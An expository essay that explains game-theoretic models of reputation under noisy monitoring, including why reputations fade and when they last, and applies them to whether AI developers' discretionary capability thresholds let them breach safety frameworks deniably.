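# How reputations fade when breaches can be excused, and whether capability thresholds give AI developers such an excuse

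## Reputation, noisy observation and capability thresholds

In game theory, a reputation is a belief that other people hold about an actor whose character they cannot inspect. The modern theory began in 1982, when the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson tried to explain why people often cooperate in dealings that both sides know will end, although the standard reasoning about self-interest predicts that neither will. Their answer, as Mailath recounts in *Reputation Effects* (2007), was that both players have reason to cooperate most of the time if each sees even a small chance that the other always repays cooperation with cooperation.

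Later work studied what happens to a reputation when the audience has only noisy evidence of conduct. A customer whose parcel arrives late, for example, cannot tell whether the courier was careless or snow caused the delay. Outsiders face a similar problem with companies that develop advanced AI. These companies have published rules about what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, but outsiders see only part of how the companies apply them.

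### Reputation as a belief about type

People are much more suspicious of a stranger selling a watch on a subway platform than of an established jeweller offering the same watch at a special price. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use this example to show how past behaviour shapes what people expect next. They distinguish two ways of modelling this. Some economists use "reputation" for a pattern of play in which everyone cooperates until somebody's first lapse, after which cooperation ends. Others assume that the audience is unsure what kind of actor it faces and learns from the actor's record. The results on fading reputations come from the second approach.

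Its central notion is the type, a characteristic that an actor knows and others do not. Only two types are needed here, a commitment type that always keeps the rule and a normal type that keeps it only when doing so is in its interest. The actor's reputation is the probability the audience assigns to its being the commitment type. An actor need not be virtuous to be the commitment type. Mailath's example is a firm whose technology happens to guarantee high effort. A normal type may also keep the rule for years because a good reputation is valuable, so a clean record alone never proves commitment.

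Audiences in these models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Take a restaurant that promises to cook everything fresh. Fresh cooking produces a good meal nine times in ten, and reheated food produces one three times in ten. A diner thinks there is one chance in five that the kitchen is the commitment type, and supposes for the moment that a normal kitchen always reheats. The diner then has a good meal. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "commitment type and good meal" by the total probability of a good meal:

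(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

After a bad meal the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The diner starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the kitchen is the commitment type. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another, and the new odds are the old odds times that ratio. A good meal is three times as probable from the commitment type (0.9 against 0.3), so a good first meal raises the odds to 3 to 4. A bad meal is seven times as probable from the normal type (0.7 against 0.1), so a bad first meal lowers the odds to 1 to 28. One good meal is therefore not enough to offset a bad one, but two slightly more than offset it.

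These ratios depend on what the diner expects a normal kitchen to do. If the diner expects it to cook fresh half the time, it produces good meals with probability 0.6, and the likelihood ratio of a good meal falls from 3 to 1.5. A bad meal now divides the odds by four instead of seven. An audience can learn about type only to the extent that it expects the types to behave differently. If the diner expects a normal kitchen always to cook fresh, meals carry no information about type, since both types would produce good meals at the same rate.

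### What the audience can observe

Economists sort these situations by what the players know about each other's past conduct. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees what everyone else did, as chess players see each other's moves. Under imperfect monitoring, players see a signal that depends on both conduct and chance.

That signal may be public or private. Railway punctuality figures are a public signal because all passengers see the same table, though none can tell how much of a bad month came from poor maintenance and how much from storms. Under private monitoring, each party has its own noisy evidence and does not know what the others have seen. The classic case is secret price cutting in a cartel, which the economist George Stigler analysed in 1964. A member whose sales drop may suspect a rival of undercutting the agreed price or may blame weak demand, and the rival does not know whether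 it is suspected. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) adds the example of trade in goods of uncertain quality, and explains that such games are much harder to analyse than those with a public signal because the players lack shared information.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) illustrates the differences with a laboratory experiment in which pairs of subjects repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. In one treatment, each subject saw the partner's actual choice. In the noisy treatments, subjects saw signals that misreported each choice one time in ten. Under public monitoring, both subjects saw both signals, so each knew how their own choice had looked to the other. Under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the partner, so a subject who had cooperated could have looked like a cheat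 without finding out.

### A firm, its customers and a noisy signal

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a small game to study reputation under a public signal. One long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived players, each of whom plays once. In Mailath's version, a firm chooses its effort and a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. Here, the firm chooses whether to keep its rule, and the customer simultaneously chooses whether to trust the firm. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

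| | Customer trusts | Customer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its rule | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm breaks its rule | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Customers never see what the firm did. After each period, a good or bad public signal appears, and later customers can see all past signals. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if the firm kept its rule and 0.3 if it broke it. These numbers are illustrative, the same as for the restaurant. Cripps and colleagues require only that a good signal be more likely if the firm kept its rule than if it broke it.

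If the firm and a customer meet only once, a normal firm breaks the rule. When the customer trusts, the firm gets 3 by breaking the rule and 2 by keeping it. When the customer distrusts, the firm gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. The customer can work out that the firm will break the rule, and so distrusts, because distrust then gives the customer 1 and trust gives 0. Each side therefore gets 1, although keep and trust would have given the firm 2 and the customer 3. Break and distrust is the only stable pair of choices, because in every other pair at least one side would gain by changing its choice.

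The customer trusts the firm only if it is at least as likely to keep its rule as to break it. Let *k* be the probability that the firm keeps its rule in this period. Trusting gives the customer 3 if the rule is kept and 0 if it is broken, an average of 3*k*. Distrusting gives 2 if the rule is kept and 1 if it is broken, an average of 2*k* + (1 − *k*), or 1 + *k*. Trusting is at least as good when 3*k* ≥ 1 + *k*, which simplifies to *k* ≥ 1/2.

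The probability *k* differs from the firm's reputation. A firm with a reputation of one in five may still deserve trust if customers expect a normal firm to keep the rule at least three times in eight, because the commitment type then contributes 0.2 to *k* and the normal type at least 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, for a total of at least one half. If customers expect a normal firm always to break the rule, *k* equals the firm's reputation, which must then itself reach one half. Under that expectation, the reputation of a firm that starts at one in five rises to 0.43 after one good signal, which is still too low, and to 0.69 after two, when customers begin to trust the firm. A single bad signal then lowers it to 0.24, and customers stop trusting the firm.

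The customer learns nothing about the firm's conduct from how the purchase turned out beyond what the public signal already shows. The customer's payoffs in the table are averages over good and bad signals. With the signal probabilities used here, the formulas of Cripps and colleagues give a trusting customer 3.5 after a good signal and −1.5 after a bad one, whatever the firm did.

### Patience and the value of being believed

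A firm that expects many more customers must weigh its gain today against the value of future trade. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A payoff two periods away is weighted by δ². A firm with δ near 1 is patient. Economists usually multiply the sum of the weighted payoffs by (1 − δ) to get an average they can compare directly with the numbers in the table. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues for another period. Aoyagi and colleagues ended each of their laboratory games with probability 0.1 after every round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

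The effect of patience is easiest to see under perfect monitoring, where customers see every choice the firm makes. Suppose they trust the firm until it first breaks its rule and never afterwards. A firm that always keeps the rule earns 2 in every period. A firm that breaks it today earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. Keeping the rule is at least as good when δ is one half or more, so a firm that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one will keep the rule, even if customers know for certain that it is the normal type.

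Noise undermines this arrangement because a firm that never breaks its rule still produces a bad signal one period in ten, and has about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one within ten periods. Customers who never forgave a bad signal would soon abandon a firm that had done nothing wrong. If they do forgive bad signals, some real breaches will also go unpunished.

The Stackelberg payoff is the benchmark for what a good name could be worth. It is what an actor would earn if it could bind itself in advance to the best course of action and be believed, and it takes its name from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with a leader and a follower in 1934. If the firm could publicly bind itself to keep its rule, the customer would trust, and the firm would earn 2. By binding itself to break the rule it would earn 1. So the Stackelberg payoff in this game is 2, twice what the firm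 gets from a single play. (Mailath points out that a firm able to bind itself to a mixture would do better still. By keeping the rule only slightly more than half the time it would hold on to the customer's trust and earn almost 2.5.)

Most firms lack a device that binds them so tightly, but reputation can take its place. A patient normal firm can earn close to 2 merely because customers think it might be the commitment type. However, Cripps and colleagues prove that such a reputation eventually fades under imperfect monitoring.

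### Safety frameworks and who applies them

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy, the earliest from September 2023; METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High threshold, beyond which the company will not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical threshold, beyond which it requires safeguards even while the model is still in development. Because these requirements are conditional,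 they place little burden on the developer until somebody concludes that a model has crossed a threshold.

That somebody is usually the developer. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations may go to this group for review and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight. OpenAI itself determined that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and announced this in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. The law has so far left this arrangement largely in place. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds, in the wording that METR reproduces, are those "used by the large frontier developer".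 The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for measurable risk tiers but lets the signatories define them. In November 2026 OpenAI called for common standards across developers, in a proposal described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

An AI developer's relationship with governments, customers and the public resembles the firm's relationship with its customers. The developer keeps its rule if it treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever an honest reading of the evidence points that way, and breaks it if it holds back because the safeguards are expensive or would delay a release. Outsiders see test results, announcements and sometimes an accident. When the evidence is ambiguous, they can't easily tell whether a decision not to declare a threshold crossed came from careful judgment or from convenience.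 A deniable defection is a deliberate breach whose visible trace could also have come from an honest error or a defensible reading of the rule. Discretionary thresholds are those whose crossing the developer decides by its own judgment. The question is whether they reduce the reputational loss from deniable defections enough that a developer of the normal type would commit them.

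## Why reputations pay at first and fade later

Between 1982 and 1992, economists worked out why a normal firm profits when customers think it might be the commitment type. In 2004, they proved that customers who see only noisy signals will almost certainly stop believing this eventually.

### The value of a small doubt

The earliest models concerned relationships with a known last round. In the best known, a chain store faces a possible rival in one town after another. When a rival opens a shop, the chain can either share the market or fight with low prices, which loses money in that town. In the last town, the chain has no further rivals to deter, so it would share the market. The last rival expects this and opens a shop. The chain then has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, because fighting there won't deter the last rival. The same reasoning applies to every earlier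 town, so the chain never fights.

Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, avoided this conclusion in 1982 by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain always fights. A normal chain then has a reason to fight early on, since sharing a market would show every later rival that it is normal. According to Mailath and Samuelson, in the equilibria they found, a normal chain behaves like one that always fights until relatively few rounds remain. Similarly, if a firm and its customers meet a known number of times and the customers are sure that the firm is normal, it breaks its rule every time and nobody trusts it. But if customers see a small chance that the firm is the commitment type, it can build a reputation for keeping its rule over a long enough series of meetings.

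Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the argument in 1989 to relationships with no known end, in which customers see everything the firm has done. Their result, as stated in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021), holds for any starting reputation and any shortfall above zero, however small. If the firm is patient enough, its average payoff in every equilibrium is at least its Stackelberg payoff minus that shortfall.

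This holds in every equilibrium, which matters because if customers know that the firm is normal, a patient firm's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on what the firm and its customers expect of each other. A small doubt about the firm's type rules out payoffs near 1.

### Why the surprises run out

Customers can wrongly distrust a reliable firm only a limited number of times. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) shows this for a firm with the same payoffs as ours. A customer distrusts the firm only if the customer thinks the probability *k* that it will keep its rule is one half or less. If the firm keeps its rule anyway, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by *k*, because the commitment type was certain to keep the rule and the customer thought the overall chance was only *k*. The firm's reputation therefore at least doubles each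 time.

Suppose customers initially think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is the commitment type. After nine surprises of this kind, its reputation is at least 0.512. From then on, *k* is always above one half, and every customer trusts the firm. The firm's reputation never falls in periods when a customer trusts it and it keeps its rule. So if the firm keeps its rule in every period, at most nine customers will distrust it.

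In the worst case those are its first nine customers. The firm then earns nothing from them and 2 from everyone who follows, for a discounted average of 2δ⁹. This is 1.98 if the discount factor δ is 0.999, 1.83 if it is 0.99, and only 0.77 if it is 0.9. The firm could get more than 0.77 by always breaking its rule, so the guarantee doesn't help a firm this impatient.

A normal firm can earn the income its reputation guarantees without always keeping its rule. Because it could always keep the rule, it earns at least as much in any equilibrium as it would by doing so, but other behavior may earn just as much. By a formula of Li and Pei, a very patient firm in this game keeps its rule only about a third of the time in some equilibria, even though customers see everything it does. For two thirds of the time it keeps the rule with probability one half, which is just enough for customers to trust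 it, and earns 2.5 on average. For the remaining third it breaks the rule, customers distrust it, and it earns 1, which brings its overall average to 2.

### The same argument with noisy signals

A firm that keeps its rule will sometimes produce a bad signal and lose some of its reputation, so the doubling argument no longer works. But Fudenberg and Levine (1992) proved in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* that the firm's guaranteed payoff still approaches the Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches 1, provided customers can statistically distinguish its possible strategies by their outcomes.

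*Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) introduced a simpler method based on relative entropy, which measures how inaccurate a forecast is. Each possible signal has a true probability and a forecast probability, and relative entropy is the average logarithm of the first divided by the second, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise.

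Suppose the firm always keeps its rule, so that a good signal has probability 0.9. A customer who distrusts the firm puts *k* at one half or less, and therefore puts the chance of a good signal at 0.6 or less. The relative entropy of such a forecast is at least

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.226.

The total of these errors over all periods cannot exceed a fixed limit. If customers start out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that the firm is the commitment type, they must give any sequence of signals at least a thousandth of the probability it would have under that type. The true probability of a sequence is therefore at most a thousand times their forecast, and the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. The expected errors from all periods add up to the average of this logarithm, so their total can't exceed 6.9 either.

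Dividing 6.9 by 0.226 gives about 31, so on average no more than 31 customers will ever distrust a firm that always keeps its rule. This is more than three times the limit of nine under perfect monitoring, but it is still a fixed number, so it has little effect on a patient firm's average payoff. If the discount factor is 0.999, each distrustful customer lowers that average by at most 0.002, and the firm can count on at least 1.94.

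The argument depends on customers continuing to learn about the firm while they distrust it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer first decides whether to buy. Unless the customer buys, the firm makes no effort that others could later observe. In one equilibrium nobody ever buys, so a firm that would have worked hard never gets to show it and earns nothing.

Evidence about the firm's type from other sources, such as former employees, can also weaken the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson consider customers who see the firm's conduct perfectly and also receive an independent hint about its type each period. Their formula still guarantees a very patient firm about 1.77 if the hints are right 60 percent of the time, but nothing if they are right more than about 78 percent of the time.

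### What the firm would earn without the doubt

Customers who know that the firm is normal can still get it to behave well some of the time by trusting it less after a bad signal. In a simple equilibrium described by Cripps and colleagues, the firm keeps its rule with probability one half in every period, so customers are just willing to trust it. They always trust it after a good signal and only occasionally after a bad one.

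The firm must be indifferent between keeping and breaking its rule. Breaking it earns the firm 1 more today but lowers the chance of a good signal by 0.6, and the next customer's trust is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain and the loss balance when a bad signal lowers the chance of trust in the next period by 0.84, from 1 to 0.16.

The trouble is that customers also have to punish the one signal in ten that is bad although the firm kept its rule. Each of these costs the firm about 1.67, so its average payoff is about 0.17 below 2. Cripps and colleagues show that no equilibrium gives a patient firm more than this if customers know its type. Writing *p* for the probability of a good signal when the firm keeps its rule and *q* for the probability when it breaks it, the cap is

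2 − (1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*),

which is about 1.83 for *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3. (The formula holds if 2*p* is greater than 1 + *q*.) A firm with one chance in a thousand of being the commitment type and a discount factor of 0.999 can count on 1.94, so customers' doubt is worth at least 0.1 per period to it.

Customers' doubt about the firm's type can raise its earnings much more when the signals are noisier. Mailath and Samuelson assume that a good signal has probability two thirds if the firm keeps its rule and one third if it breaks it. If customers know that the firm is normal, it breaks its rule in every period and earns 1, however patient it is. If they see any chance that it is the commitment type, it earns at least 1.75, provided it is patient enough.

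### Why the reputation cannot last

All these guarantees concern a firm's average payoff as calculated at the start. Cripps and colleagues asked what happens later on, and published their answer in *Econometrica* in 2004. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every signal is possible whatever the firm does, so no single signal proves a breach.
- The firm's conduct affects how often each signal appears, so anyone who saw enough signals could tell whether it was consistently keeping its rule.
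- Customers have only one best response to a firm that always keeps its rule, and a normal firm that expects this response would rather break the rule.

The firm and its customers satisfy all of these assumptions, as their payoffs and signal probabilities show. Cripps and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, a normal firm's reputation converges to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium, for any discount factor below 1 and any starting reputation below certainty.

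The result is easiest to understand if the firm and its customers act only on the firm's current reputation. Customers must then always see some chance that a normal firm will break its rule. If they were sure that even a normal firm would keep its rule today, they would learn nothing about the firm's type from today's signal and would treat it the same way tomorrow whatever the signal was. A normal firm would then gain nothing by keeping its rule and would break it. Because customers always see some chance of this, they learn a little about the firm's type from every signal, and over time this information adds up.

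Cripps and colleagues prove the theorem without this restriction. They argue by contradiction, first supposing that a normal firm's reputation has some chance of never fading to zero.

The firm's reputation must eventually settle down. Customers who use Bayes' rule can't expect tomorrow's signal to move their belief in a particular direction, because they would already have changed it. If the firm's reputation is one half today, the average of its possible values tomorrow is also one half. This property makes the reputation a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. A normal firm's reputation can't converge to 1, so if it doesn't converge to 0, it must converge to a value in between.

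Once the firm's reputation has settled there, customers must expect both types to behave almost identically. Suppose they think a normal firm will break its rule with probability *b*. The probability of a good signal is then 0.6*b* lower for a normal firm than for the commitment type. If the firm's reputation is *r*, at least one of the two signals must move it by at least *r*(1 − *r*) × 0.6*b*. A settled reputation no longer moves, so *b* must have shrunk towards zero.

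Customers who expect even a normal firm to keep its rule will trust it. They will keep trusting it for a long time whatever signals appear, because a few more signals hardly change what they expect.

The firm sees the same public signals as its customers, so it can work out that they have reached this point. It would gain 1 by breaking its rule today. The breach might still hurt it in the distant future, but a firm that discounts the future gives that little weight. If its discount factor is 0.9, even losing 3 in every period, the most its payoffs allow, would not outweigh a gain of 1 today if the losses began 33 periods from now. A normal firm therefore breaks its rule.

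Customers can follow this reasoning too, so they must expect a normal firm to break its rule. This contradicts the supposition that they had become almost certain the firm would keep the rule, which completes the proof.

A normal firm with a settled reputation is therefore always tempted to breach. Each breach does it almost no harm, because customers have nearly stopped learning from individual signals. But if the firm breaches regularly, bad signals become more frequent, and customers eventually notice.

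The theorem doesn't cover every kind of commitment. Suppose the commitment type keeps its rule at random, half the time. Customers are then indifferent between trusting and distrusting it, so they have more than one best response. A patient normal firm can behave the same way forever, as in the simple equilibrium described earlier, and customers will never learn which type it is.

### What happens after the reputation has gone

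Cripps and colleagues also show that, as a normal firm's reputation fades, the firm's and customers' behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the game in which the firm's type is known. Some trust can survive in such an equilibrium. When the probabilities of a good signal are 0.9 and 0.3, a patient firm's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 1.83. At the upper end, customers know the firm's type but still trust it most of the time, because they reward good signals and punish bad ones. With the noisier signals of two thirds and one third, the only outcome is that the firm breaks its rule in every period and nobody trusts it.

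Trust can also collapse for good when the signals are more accurate. Under a technical condition, Cripps and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which a normal firm almost certainly ends up breaking its rule in every period, and its customers end up always distrusting it. If the firm is patient enough, the same equilibrium begins with a long stretch in which the firm mostly keeps its rule and customers mostly trust it. Early customers may therefore be much better off than late ones, and Cripps and colleagues point out that customers might care a good deal about their place in the queue.

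If everyone can see a firm's conduct, the firm may keep its reputation forever, because a patient normal firm will keep its rule rather than lose all trust after one breach. Customers then learn nothing from its good conduct, since they expect it from both types of firm, so its reputation stays where it started.

Perfect monitoring doesn't always preserve a reputation, though. Cripps and colleagues consider a commitment type that keeps its rule three times in four, again chosen at random. Even customers who see every choice can't distinguish this type from a normal firm by any single choice, so each choice is a noisy signal of the firm's type. The theorem therefore applies, and a normal firm's reputation fades. A reputation for keeping a promise that allows occasional exceptions can fade in the same way, even when every exception is visible, if nobody can predict when the exceptions will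 occur.

### When the firm does not know its own reputation

In the original theorem the firm can always calculate its reputation, because it knows everything its customers have seen. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004 working paper, final version 2007) drops this assumption. Its model has a firm that can't observe the past choices of its single long-lived customer. Those choices may affect what the customer concludes from a public signal. For example, a company that watches the market price draws different conclusions depending on its own past output, which others don't know.

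This could in principle protect the firm's reputation, because a firm that doesn't know what its customer thinks may not know when a breach would go almost unnoticed, and might keep its rule out of caution. But the protection doesn't last. If the customer has become convinced that the firm will keep its rule and acts accordingly, the customer's conduct affects the public signals, and the firm eventually becomes almost certain that the customer is convinced. It then has the same reason to break the rule as before. The proof must also assume that enough signals would reveal the customer's conduct as well as the firm's.

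The later paper also shows that for any reputation level above zero, however low, there is a date after which a normal firm's reputation has almost certainly fallen below that level for good. The same date applies to every equilibrium. There is a similar date in relationships with a known last round, if that round is far enough away. The behaviour of the firm and its customer approaches what economists call a correlated equilibrium, in which each does the best it can but their choices may be linked through what they have seen in the past.

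### Patience against elapsed time

A patient firm can be sure of nearly its full Stackelberg payoff and also sure to lose its reputation, because the two results hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the firm's starting reputation and ask how patient it must be to earn nearly 2 on average from the beginning. Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and ask what happens to its reputation over time. As its reputation falls, the firm would need more patience for the same guarantee, and eventually more than it has.

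The table gives the lowest average payoff that a firm can expect from a given moment on, calculated from the relative-entropy argument for two discount factors.

| Reputation at that moment | Guarantee if δ = 0.99 | Guarantee if δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| One in a thousand | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| One in a million | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| One in a billion | 0.17 | 1.82 |

A guarantee below 1 is useless because the firm can get at least 1 by always breaking its rule. A guarantee below 1.83 no longer shows that the firm does better than it could if customers knew its type. The less patient firm reaches that point when its reputation falls to about 15 percent, and the more patient firm only when its reputation falls to about one in 150 million. The guarantees are minimum payoffs, so a firm may earn more, but they show why very patient firms can benefit from a reputation that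 most people would regard as already lost.

A lucky run of good signals can also restore the reputation for a while, which raises the guarantee again. Mailath and Samuelson note that this is always possible but becomes less likely over time.

What happens in the distant future can matter to others even though the firm discounts it heavily. Mailath and Samuelson point out that outsiders often meet a relationship when it is already under way and do not know how old it is. A regulator may also care about late customers as much as early ones. Cripps and colleagues took their theorem as a sign that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing doubt about the firm's type, such as occasional changes of type.

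### How long the fading takes

We can't tell from the theorems how long a reputation will last in practice. Li and Pei point out that the 2004 result doesn't cover the speed of convergence or behaviour within a given time. The deadline in the later paper exists for every game, but the paper doesn't calculate it.

A simpler calculation gives a rough idea of how many signals it takes, on average, for a normal firm's reputation to fall to 5 percent. Suppose the firm breaks its rule at random at a fixed rate, and customers know this rate but not the firm's type. They start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it is the commitment type.

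Each signal multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Even odds have a log of 0, and a reputation of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, which have a log of −2.94. The number of signals needed to fall from even odds to 5 percent is therefore roughly 2.94 divided by the average fall in log odds per signal. That average is again a relative entropy, between the signals of a normal firm and those of the commitment type.

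If a normal firm always breaks its rule, a good signal has probability 0.3 and a bad one 0.7. The average fall is then

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 1.03,

and the firm's reputation reaches 5 percent after about three signals. If it breaks its rule one time in ten, it produces good signals with probability 0.84, against 0.9 for the commitment type. The average fall is now

0.84 × ln(0.84 / 0.9) + 0.16 × ln(0.16 / 0.1) ≈ 0.0172,

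and the process takes about 170 signals. The table adds a firm that breaks its rule one time in a hundred.

| A normal firm breaks its rule | Chance of a bad signal | Average fall in log odds per signal | Signals until its reputation is 5 percent | Breaches in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.70 | 1.03 | 3 | 3 |
| One time in ten | 0.16 | 0.0172 | 170 | 17 |
| One time in a hundred | 0.106 | 0.000197 | 15,000 | 150 |

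The commitment type, a firm that always keeps its rule, still produces a bad signal with probability 0.10. With one signal a week, customers would need about three weeks to recognize a firm that always broke its rule. They would need more than three years, or about 170 signals, if the firm broke it one time in ten, and nearly three centuries if it broke it one time in a hundred. An AI developer that settled five threshold questions a year would take 34 years to produce 170 signals.

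A reputation fades slowly when a normal firm rarely breaks its rule, because each signal then has little effect on customers' beliefs. If a normal firm always breaks its rule, one bad signal lowers its reputation from 0.50 to 0.125. If it breaks the rule one time in a hundred, a bad signal is only slightly more likely from a normal firm than from the commitment type (0.106 against 0.10), so a customer who sees one has almost no reason to suspect anything but bad luck. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.106, or about 0.943, and the firm's reputation falls from 0.50 to about 0.485. A good signal then raises it by less than 0.002.

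When breaches are rare, the information in each signal is roughly proportional to the square of the breach rate. A firm that breaks its rule a tenth as often therefore takes about a hundred times as long to lose its reputation, and commits about ten times as many breaches in that time. As the last column of the table shows, a firm that always breaks its rule commits about three breaches before its reputation falls to 5 percent, while one that breaks it one time in a hundred commits about 150. A sufficiently patient firm can thus gain more in total from rare breaches than from frequent ones.

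These times are averages, and individual firms may differ a good deal from them. After 15,000 signals, about one in nine firms that break their rule 1% of the time would still have a reputation above one half through luck.

The fixed breach rates are also only illustrative. In equilibrium, a normal firm would change its conduct as its reputation changed, and customers would take this into account. If they were certain that a normal firm would break its rule at most one time in a hundred, they would trust it even after learning its type. Learning that a firm is normal hurts it only if customers expect it to behave worse once they know.

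## Conditions under which a reputation lasts

The fading theorem relies on the fact that customers who apply Bayes' rule to an unlimited supply of informative signals eventually learn anything that stays fixed. Mailath and Samuelson use this fact to classify the ways a reputation can avoid fading. A normal firm's reputation may therefore survive if its type can change, if customers see too few signals, or if they misread the signals they see. It may also survive if the firm has no reason to break its rule.

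### Firms whose type can change

Cripps and colleagues had in mind models in which a player's type occasionally changes, including those of Bengt Holmström, Christopher Phelan, and Mailath and Samuelson.

To see how this works, suppose the managers of our firm leave with probability one in a thousand after each period, and customers don't notice. New managers have a one in five chance of being the commitment type, whatever their predecessors were like. After each signal, customers first apply Bayes' rule and then allow for a possible change of managers. If bad signals have brought the firm's reputation down to one in a million, its reputation at the start of the next period is

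0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. However bad the firm's record, its reputation never starts a later period below this level. If customers expect normal managers always to break the rule, about eight good signals in a row will bring it from there to above one half. From one in a million, it would take thirteen.

This floor also guarantees the managers a payoff that doesn't shrink over time. The relative-entropy argument still applies, except that customers must always allow for the chance that a reliable manager has just left, so their forecasts never become perfect. If the managers always keep the rule, the average number of customers who distrust them is at most 38, plus one for every 226 periods. With a discount factor of 0.999, which already includes the chance of leaving, normal managers are guaranteed a payoff of about 1.92 after any history. Ekmekci,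 Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, proposed a test of this kind, under which a reputation lasts if a patient player can secure its commitment payoff after every history, not only at the start.

Changes of manager must be rare. If managers had a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving each period, their discount factor could be at most 0.99, and the guarantee would fall to about 1.36, less than the 1.83 they might earn from customers who knew their type. Customers must also believe that new managers may differ from old ones, as outsiders might after a change of leadership at an AI developer. If normal managers always chose normal successors, the guarantee would disappear.

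### Voters who can dismiss a politician

Sometimes the audience decides when to replace the person it is judging. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), each period's voter sees the incumbent politician's past performance and either keeps the incumbent or draws a newcomer from a pool. The officeholder then secretly chooses whether to work or shirk, and performance is only a noisy sign of that choice. Good politicians always work, while opportunists like holding office but dislike effort.

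If effort is only a small burden, performance is a precise signal of effort, and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But the same conditions allow equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In these equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent whose reputation is better than a newcomer's, because they think an opportunist with that reputation is more likely to shirk than one who is new to office.

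Kartik and colleagues prove that when conditions are too poor for any equilibrium in which opportunists always work, every equilibrium still leads eventually to permanent effort. Opportunists shirk until their records look so bad that voters prefer a newcomer. Each good politician has some chance of reaching a reputation high enough never to be at risk again, and eventually one does. Voters therefore benefit when bad politicians' reputations fade, because they can see whom to dismiss. This requires that the pool include some good candidates and that voters be able to replace politicians easily.

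### Customers with short memories

If customers see only recent conduct, they never collect enough evidence to determine the firm's type. Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple version of a 2011 model by Qingmin Liu, with the same payoffs as our firm's. Each customer sees without error whether the firm kept its rule in the previous period, but knows nothing about earlier periods. The simple version requires at least an even chance that the firm is the commitment type, although Liu's full model does not. The table describes an equilibrium for a discount factor of 0.99.

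| In the previous period the firm | A normal firm now | The customer now | A normal firm's average payoff from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept its rule | breaks it | trusts | 2.00 |
| broke its rule | keeps it half the time | trusts 49 percent of the time | 1.99 |

A normal firm with a clean record breaks its rule at once. It then keeps the rule half the time, just often enough for customers to trust it, until its record is clean again and it can exploit the next customer. In the long run it breaks its rule two thirds of the time.

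Customers understand all this and still trust a firm with a clean record. The commitment type always has a clean record, while a normal firm has one only a third of the time, so a customer who starts with even odds that the firm is the commitment type raises them to 3 to 1 after seeing a clean record. The firm's reputation never fades for good because once a clean period follows a breach, the next customer won't know about the breach.

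Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied a similar market in which customers see the last *K* periods. A normal firm cheats once it has *K* clean periods in a row, then chooses at random between good and bad conduct until it has *K* in a row again. If *K* is large enough, a very patient firm earns close to its Stackelberg payoff after every history. This lasting reputation is valuable to the firm but does little for customers who arrive just as the firm completes its *K* clean periods.

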